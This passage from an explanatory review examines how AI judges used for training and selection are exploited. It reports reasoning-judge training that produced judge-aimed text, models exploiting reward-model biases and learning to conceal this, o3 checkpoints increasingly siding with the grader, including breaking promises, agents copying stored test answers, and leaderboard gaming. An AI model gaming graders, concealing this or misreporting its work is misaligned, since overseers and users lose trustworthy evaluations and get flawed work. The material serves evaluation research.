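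This looks like the school maths result, but random errors by the judge could be enough to explain it. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem, and the judge accepts a random 30% of wrong programs. The judge would accept a single attempt 30% of the time, but it would accept at least one of 16 attempts 99.7% of the time. So the wider gap does not show that the chosen programs share a trait that exploits the judge. Someone using the system would still receive a broken program that the judge had approved.

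The same arithmetic makes a late success suspicious. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as

(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the chance that the model solves the problem on one attempt, ε is the false-positive rate and ρ is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, 91% are. An answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be of the second kind.

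Different judges gave very different results on the same 1,920 programs. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap was 38 points, and with Gemma-3-12B it was 52. With Llama-3.1-8B it was −11 points under strict instructions and +72 under lenient ones, so the wording of the instructions affected that judge's results more than whether the code worked.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accepted a candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate's answer in both tests, and both figures come from a set of 128 questions.

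Chen and colleagues' model of the judge as a solver explains why. A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The actual rate of 71.9% is far too high for a judge working independently, so seeing the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge's own, whatever its instructions.

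Completely hiding the candidate's answer gave almost the same result as committing first. On the full test set, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used this judge as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The rule also worked for a Llama judge and on answers from the Gemma runs. An ordinary Qwen3-4B judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the inflated Gemma runs, but no more than 1% when it solved the problems without seeing the candidate's answers.

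The two judges differed in how they graded as well as in the order of their work. The first gave a score and the second had to match answers exactly, so the matching rule may account for part of the fall. Accuracy also did not rise when the stricter judge supplied the reward. That judge was right 93% of the time when it solved the problems itself, while the model in training was right about 20% of the time, so a developer with such a judge could use its answers instead.

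Few developers use the rule. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation packages. None of the 24 judges to which the rule could apply used it, and nine were instructed to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

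When a judge commits to its own solution before grading, its ability to solve the problem limits how well it can grade. In Zhou's programming test, committing first reduced the best-of-16 gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. A judge that compares working code with its own broken solution may reject the working code.

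Gozel found the same problem with much stronger models. This experiment also comes closest to evolution under a capable fixed judge with a hidden check at every step. In each of twelve rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small programming task, and the best two became examples for the next round. Half of a solution's score came from tests available during the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A second set of tests was hidden from both the search and the judge. Gozel counted a solution as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

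One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. Most solutions also merged intervals with a gap between them, so 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. The visible tests did not cover this case. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and praised it.

| Task and judge | False successes out of 96 (two runs) | Final share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ordinary judge | 90 and 93 | 67% and 67% |
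| Intervals, judge commits first | 0 and 0 | 100% and 100% |
| Durations, ordinary judge | 37 and 41 | 100% and 100% |
| Durations, judge commits first | 50 and 75 | 96% and 67% |

On the interval task, the judge's committed solution was correct, and comparing candidates against it eliminated the problem. The other task was to read durations written as text. There the judge's solution accepted badly formed input, so candidates gained by matching the judge even where it was wrong. In one run, the population ended with exactly the judge's score on the hidden tests, 67%.

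The interval result meets the three conditions for a judge-exploiting trait better than any of the evolutionary searches over prompts and skills. The trait is a line of code that later solutions could copy, and the hidden tests show it is wrong. There is also separate evidence of the judge's bias, because the judge, Opus 4.8, solved the interval task correctly in only one of three attempts, and its own solutions contained versions of the same misunderstanding. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it in all three attempts. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, there were only 4 false successes, and the population ended with correct code.

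However, the gap opened in the first round, because Sonnet 5 tended to make the error even without selection favoring it. The judge kept the error in the population when a better judge would have removed it.

Gozel's study used only four tasks, and on two of them Sonnet 5 wrote correct code from the start, so no gap could open. All four also failed the rule Gozel had set for admitting tasks, but Gozel reported them anyway. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has an interest in finding faults in them, but has published the tests and every candidate's results for others to check. The most useful part of the study may be asking a judge to solve a few tasks and running its answers against hidden tests. This cost pennies and correctly predicted where committing first would help.

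### Judges that reason before they score

Most open-ended work has no single answer for a judge to commit to. For such work, developers have turned to judges that reason at length before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained with these judges turn out better.

They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They kept each judge fixed and used its scores as the reward for training three other small models for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then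 scored those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Judges that scored immediately produced the curve that Gao and colleagues had described. The trained models eventually received almost perfect scores from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and a penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent it. Giving the judge a checklist for each request, written by the gold judge, improved its agreement with the gold judge but did not prevent the collapse either.

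With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had not become better at the tasks. It consistently failed to do what the user asked and added text aimed at the judge that made the failure look like the right response.

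The gold judge rated these outputs highly despite instructions to look for attempts to win a high score by manipulation. Rewriting the instructions to target this pattern did not help.

The outputs also succeeded on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of difficult practical requests. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two sets, second only to OpenAI's o3 on both. It too relied on text written to influence the judge. The other two small models did less well, so the result depends partly on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI.

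The reasoning judges' training made a large difference. Judges that practised reasoning without seeing the gold judge's reasoning led to the familiar collapse in gold scores. A judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning may learn its blind spots as well as its standards, so that the same answers fool both. Liu and colleagues do not test this directly, but it would explain why training against a closer copy of the gold judge led to higher gold scores without better work.

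Ordinary accuracy tests did little to predict how training with a judge would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first got 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got 85.9. Training with the two judges led to completely different behaviour, and the reasoning judge led to higher gold scores despite its slightly lower agreement.

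These results limit what a stronger model can do as a hidden check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one from another model family, argues that the stronger judge need not be perfectly accurate. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. This holds for general leniency, but not for a bias for or against a trait that is spreading. If answers grow longer during training and the stronger judge marks down long answers, its scores can fall without any loss of quality. The opposite error, where its scores rise while quality falls, is more serious, and it happened with the reasoning judges. Both curves rose together because both judges rated the same text highly, and only reading the outputs revealed that the work had got worse.

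## From single tricks to a general tendency to please the judge

The faulty line of code that persisted in Gozel's interval experiment worked on one judge for one task. A language model can also develop a general tendency to work out what its judge rewards and produce it. Both raise the score, but the general tendency could carry over to tasks and judges outside the selection process.

### A fixed feature or a guess about the judge

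A male swordtail has a sword whatever the female he is courting prefers. Most of the animal signals described earlier are fixed features like this, and so is a prompt that tells an agent to write firmly. Suppose a second agent's prompt tells it to consider who will grade its market report and to write what that grader would like. If the second agent learns that the judge favours confidence, both agents will write firm reports. If it learns that a new judge favours caution, it will start to hedge, while the first agent will still write firmly. The second agent's trait can be called judge-modelling.

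In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study this trait, which they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

Judge-modelling can produce good work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. An AI-controlled boat hacked its reward by spinning, although it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might see that it could pass a coding test by storing the expected answers, but solve the task properly only because it expects the grader to be competent enough to catch the shortcut.

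The two traits also tend to exploit different biases. A model that tries to guess what a judge rewards would be unlikely to think of triple spacing, the hidden preference that Wang and colleagues found in a reward model, but random variation could produce it. Judge-modelling works better for biases that the model has read about or can infer, and it can exploit these before any selection for the particular feature. But the model may guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise that it is in a test of dangerous requests and still wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying every instruction.

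An answer that pleases several judges is weak evidence of judge-modelling, because it may simply look plausible, as the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment did. A better test changes what the candidate believes about its judge. *Inferring the Overseer* (Henry, 2024), a post from the evaluation company Atla, proposed telling an agent its judge's true identity in one conversation, a false identity in another and nothing in a third. An agent that scores higher when it knows the truth is adapting to the judge. The post gives no results.

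### Why varied training may favour the general tendency

Training can spread traits that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning on language models. Under this equation, a trait can spread by occurring in high-scoring answers, even if something else in those answers earned the score. In models trained with group relative policy optimization, the equation's estimates closely tracked how common the traits became.

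Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, meaning types of task with their own rules for reward. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because considering what the grader rewards could help in all of them.

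A simplified example shows why a variety of environments matters. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the environments. In each environment, the model can use either a local trick that works only there or judge-modelling, which works everywhere. At the start, the local trick is 1,000 times as common as judge-modelling. Each round in which a strategy could earn a reward multiplies its weight by 1.01, and practice at judge-modelling in one environment carries over fully to the others.

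| Environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of judge-modelling | Judge-modelling relative to the trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | 7.7 |

The trick stays ahead of judge-modelling when there is only one environment. With ten, each trick is rewarded for only 100 rounds while judge-modelling is rewarded for all 1,000, which is enough to make up for being rare at the start. The example is too favourable to judge-modelling in one respect, because real training cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries.

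An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes how correct methods can lose this competition. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from biology, in which a strategy's share p changes at the rate p(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. A correct method that is difficult and specific to one field can have below-average fitness and lose share to an easier method that works widely, such as brute computation.

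Models seem to differ in how far a tendency carries over from one environment to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, hacking learned through supervised training on some coding problems spread to others much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. In the example above, judge-modelling would lose its advantage entirely if models had to learn it afresh in each environment.

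Varied tasks also favour other general traits. If one fixed judge rewards headings on every task, an instruction to use headings raises the score on all of them, and a model gains little by thinking about the judge. Modelling the judge helps more when each task has its own rubric, because no single feature will satisfy them all. Checking figures is also a general habit, and varied training should favour it wherever the judge can recognise accurate work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that could score equally well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

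### Exploiting biases held back from training

A model that learns to exploit some biases may later exploit others it never practised. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by repeating an earlier experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it.

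The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. The model then wrote several answers to each of many ordinary requests, and a language model counted how many of the biases each answer exploited. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. This stage used 46 of the biases. They held back five others by removing examples where those biases were relevant, so the model was trained on descriptions of the five but not on exploiting them.

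The team then asked 100 questions for each of five practised biases and each of the five held-out ones. Preference training raised the rate of exploitation on both sets. Compared with the model that had only read the documents, the model trained to imitate the high-scoring answers exploited practised biases more often and held-out ones less often.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter let through some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the answer did not exploit it. A model that imitates such answers learns not to exploit that bias. In preference training, neither answer in a pair exploits the held-out bias, so the model learns from the fact that the preferred answer exploits more of the other biases. If this is right, training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones teaches a general tendency to please the judge more readily than training that only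 imitates preferred answers.

The model's internal activity also provides some evidence of a general tendency. One internal feature became active when the model exploited quite different biases, for instance by recommending films or writing needless decimal places. This suggests that the separate habits share a mechanism, although the feature also responds to ordinary technical text.

Llama's tendency to please the judge applied mainly to biases it had already studied. When it read about a new bias in a news article, it was only slightly more likely to exploit it if the article attributed the preference to a reward model rather than to someone else, and the difference could be due to chance. A version of the experiment with Anthropic's Haiku model showed a clearer effect, and the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

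Further training taught the Llama model to conceal what it was doing. Before this training, it often mentioned reward-model biases under automated questioning, but afterwards it almost never did. One of the biases in the documents was a severe penalty for answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment was another way to get a higher score from the supposed reward model.

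### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader and another authority disagreed. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and the developers prefer single ones, while in another's these preferences are reversed.

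The copies then write code. Let R₁ be the share of programs with a feature when the grader likes it and the other authority does not, and R₂ the share when their preferences are reversed. The measure is

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂)),

which is positive when the model sides with the grader. Teaching only the grader's preference would be ambiguous, because a model might assume that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt has a different problem. GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the users' style, which a model might do precisely because it expects a grader to reward that choice.

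To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most tests, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. That explanation is reasonable, but the measure has still not been equally convincing for every authority.

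They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Their choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

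Another experiment used preferences with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although finishing the task meant breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set switches the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
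|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log scale above. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents. Most of the change therefore came from the model becoming much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint was also far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader in a second test, where it could get ahead by falsifying regulatory reports.

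This is the best evidence here that ordinary training for capability can strengthen judge-modelling. But it comes from one training run, and the grader in the documents scores code automatically, so a language-model judge might affect behaviour differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo's training may have been less extensive or less varied than o3's, or the effect may be specific to o3.

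### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win approval without teaching them about any bias. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou instructed the writing models to remain truthful.

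In one method, the writing model trained on the message that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member would think of the messages, which is close to training it directly to model the judge. Models trained with text feedback beat those trained with the first method by an average of 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media, so learning to predict the audience brought only a small advantage.

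The next table gives results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. The last two columns show the share of pitches that misrepresented the product for sales, and the share of messages containing disinformation for the other tasks.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive or false before | Deceptive or false after |
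|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception or disinformation rose in five of the six rows. In sales, the rises were only three or four extra deceptive pitches among the 1,024 products tested, little more than the variation between repeated measurements. Qwen's social-media posts provide much stronger evidence, since about 32 more of them were false. One gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said "at least 78". Llama's posts were the exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate.

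GPT-4o did the counting, and people who checked 100 of its labels mostly agreed with them. El and Zou had no comparison group trained on messages picked at random, so some of the change could come from training a model on its own writing.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, the gains in approval with text feedback were larger on average. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% relative to its starting level, averaged over both models and methods, and populist rhetoric rose by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, so a model can evidently win more votes from some audiences without inventing more facts.

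The simulated audience has the right structure to stand in for a judge because it is a fixed language model that compares two messages with no source to check them against. Its preferences also resemble those of real buyers in at least one case. People chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated audience's rate.

But audience members chose what appealed to them and were not asked to grade accuracy, which differs from the task a company would normally give a judge. If the seller only wants sales, the audience's choice measures intended quality fairly well, and deception is a harm to other people. If the seller wants honest pitches that sell, an invented product detail that wins customers is a judge-exploiting trait. A judge given the product description and told to penalize false claims might reject that detail,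 so these rates of deception should not be applied to such a judge.

### Whether the tendency appears without teaching

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the researchers largely put the trait into the model themselves. The model read a list of biases, and the team instructed it to maximize the reward model's score when they generated training examples. The results show that a model can extend such a tendency to biases it has not practised, but not how often a model would acquire the tendency from a judge's scores alone.

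The objection is weaker against the o3 results. The documents supplied false beliefs about what the grader wanted, but the same kind of documents affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one. The difference came from the training in between, which was meant to improve capability. El and Zou told their models not to deceive, so the instructions can't explain why deception rose. Their experiment does not show whether the models learned to model their audience or just picked up a more persuasive style.

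Other models have learned to exploit a judge during training meant to teach them something useful. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden faults. When the reward was a score for how concerning each investigation looked, or a simple pass or fail, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Either habit could be a fixed trick, because nobody tested whether the auditor would change its findings if it believed the judge rewarded something else.

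Exploitation is also easier to produce in some settings than in others. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes without being told to, but the researchers had built those loopholes into all four training games. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to hack their rewards through reinforcement learning, even with 26 types of exploit available across about 750 coding problems.

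Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-seeking of current AI systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general motive. Højmark and colleagues cite one of the few figures from a developer's own training. Anthropic found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Judge-modelling could be less common than this, because a model can be aware of a grader without changing its work to please it, or more common if the monitor missed some cases.

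## Evidence from systems in use

Companies and public leaderboards already use AI judges to select prompts and models, usually without a hidden check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization in production. The prompts were for agents that reviewed contracts and checked legal compliance, and for a judge of code quality.

### Prompt optimization in production

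In the legal work, the candidate is an agent's prompt. One model works out why the agent failed some test cases, a second drafts a few edits to the prompt, and a third reviews the edits. The agent then repeats the tests, and the system keeps the edits unless the pass rate on the training cases falls.

For free-form contract work, a language model judges whether the agent's answer meets a written expectation. In the compliance tests, simple rules check the agent's verdict on a clause and the passage it quotes, and a language model judges only whether the agent's reasons agree with a human reviewer's.

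The code-quality work reversed these roles by making the judge the candidate, selected by how closely its ratings agreed with reference scores. The judge rated software repositories from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to improve that agreement. All the models came from one company's 2026 family.

Wahi sorts eleven failures into four classes: judge bias, faults in the test program, wrong labels and reward hacking. One judge bias was towards surface polish. A piece of software requested memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. This is evidence of bias but not of exploitation, because nobody had selected the software for its score from the judge.

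Another judge gave a punctuation error more weight than an illegal contract term. The contract clause set a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which broke the rules for such contracts, and it also contained a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. Wahi blames the judge, and a human expert agreed that the verdict was wrong. However, another test case mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop. If the reference answer for this clause named the semicolon, that answer was partly at fault.

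The next table lists four things that raised scores without improving the work. Only the first depended on a judge bias.

| What raised the score | Effect | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Filling explanations with the judge's preferred terms | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | Judge bias |
| Replacing the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | Test program |
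| Deleting correct rules about tax clauses | Agreement with the labels rose | Wrong label |
| Reading stored answers | 100% instead of 68.1% | Files left within the agent's reach |

A better judge would not have prevented the other three cases. In the second, the judge had lost its scoring guide and produced text that the test program could not read, so the program silently entered 3 for every rating. By chance, those 3s were closer to the human average than the original ratings. In the third, a program that loaded human reviews had marked a faulty contract as compliant, and the optimizer removed the rules that led the agent to disagree with that label. In the fourth, agents with access to files found the results of earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They were caught because they passed the mistaken test about the full stop, which an agent that had not copied the answers would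 have failed.

The padded explanations come close to meeting all the conditions for a judge-exploiting trait. The instruction to use the preferred terms was part of the prompt, so later versions could inherit it. The judge had failed a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase, which is separate evidence of the bias. Wahi also reports that the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

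The size of the increase is less certain. Each compliance test has at most 19 cases. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be out of 5, 10 or 15. If both figures come from the same test, they cover different numbers of cases.

The largest contract test gives the best evidence of improvement. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine more passes) on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points (two more passes) on 19 cases that the optimizer never saw. This is some evidence against memorization, but the same judge scored both groups, so a phrase that exploits the judge on one contract could also work on the next.

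Wahi had little success improving the code-quality judge by rewriting its scoring guide. The judge's score exactly matched the reference score for 25 of 54 repositories at the start and for 23 after four rewrites. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised the number of exact matches to 28. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so the gain is mostly in agreement with another model.

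Serious failures were intermittent. Wahi's checks blocked or reversed 13 edits over about fifty rounds, none of them on the largest contract test. Wahi warns against using the list of failures to estimate how common each one is, because nobody searched for failures systematically.

### AlpacaEval and long answers

A public leaderboard can also drive selection, although nobody runs it as an evolutionary search. Developers advertise high scores, copy the methods behind them and drop methods that score badly. AlpacaEval used a fixed language model as its judge.

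AlpacaEval 2.0 tests a model on 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's answers with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The benchmark's makers did not at first correct for length because people also preferred longer answers. PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page reports that people chose the noticeably longer answer 64% of the time and the first version's judge chose it 68% of the time. This small difference was little indication of what would happen when developers competed on the score.

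*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length could change a model's win rate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. The judge dates from 2023, and most of the 2026 judges described earlier penalize padding instead.

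Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model, they fit the judge's verdicts with

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψγ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here θ is the model's general strength against the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The value of φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. To correct the score, they remove the length term and average logistic(θ + ψγ) over all the instructions.

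For example, suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term contributes 0.6. The judge then prefers the model with probability logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its instructions changed from concise to detailed. Of the 20 models that Dubois and colleagues list, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the rankings and Guanaco-13B fell 12. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which led Dubois and colleagues to suggest that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

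Another judge may have caused some of this. Three of the listed models fell eight places, and the names of all three include PairRM, a reward model that compares pairs of answers. If PairRM favoured length, training or selection with it would have produced long answers even if nobody was trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

The correction also created a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving unchanged those that compared well with the baseline's and were similar in length. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after it, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

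Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval's rankings against those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of only 0.91 for 20 top models when it introduced a rival benchmark. Models of similar ability are harder to rank, which may explain the lower figure.

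AlpacaEval is no longer a useful guide to the best models. The software company Klu, in *What is AlpacaEval?*, calls it stale as of October 2026 because its official leaderboard dates from December 2024. The highest entry, at 86.5%, is a deliberate attack called NullModel, which answers every instruction with the same text. AlpacaEval's makers have long advised against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of March 26 and October 23, 2026 for the original judge, so developers can no longer compare new models under it.

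Some ordinary entries look suspicious too. A model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 76.7% in the final results, whereas GPT-4o had scored 57.5% in a July 2024 snapshot. Length explains almost none of this, because correcting for it lowered the small model's score only from 77.8% to 76.7%. The model may have exploited another of the judge's preferences, but a leaderboard score alone is not enough to establish that.

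### Human voters and private tests

Chatbot Arena uses human judges. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site estimates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model 100 points ahead of another beats it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. This practice is best-of-N selection with human votes as the score.

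To test how much it could help, the team secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Random variation in the votes easily explains this 17-point gap, since two identical entries with error bars of about ±21 points differ by about 12 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and chance is less likely to produce that 38-point gap.

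LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but LMArena notes that the figure depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. The objection is fair, and Singh and colleagues also give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a win rate from 50% to about 52%. LMArena adds that new votes soon remove the advantage, that any company may test several versions, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024.

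New votes remove an advantage due to luck, but not one due to a style voters consistently like. LMArena regards any lasting gain as a real improvement in the model, which is true if the aim is to please voters, but a developer who wants accurate answers would need another test. The programmer Simon Willison objects that LMArena's first reply ignored the incentive for companies to enter dozens of versions and publish the best.

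Singh and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a model judge. Increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that this result is not evidence about human votes. It is still relevant to model judges, although the models may have become better at the kinds of request that Arena users make.

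Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in a launch post that advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). Meta released a different version to the public.

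The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena also added the public version, which ranked much lower. It was 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and below older models such as GPT-4o, according to AINews.

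Meta replied that it had tuned the experimental version for chat and routinely tried different versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that the rules did not specifically forbid this and that Meta had labelled the version experimental. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Arena said Meta should have made the tuning clearer, and announced changes to its policies.

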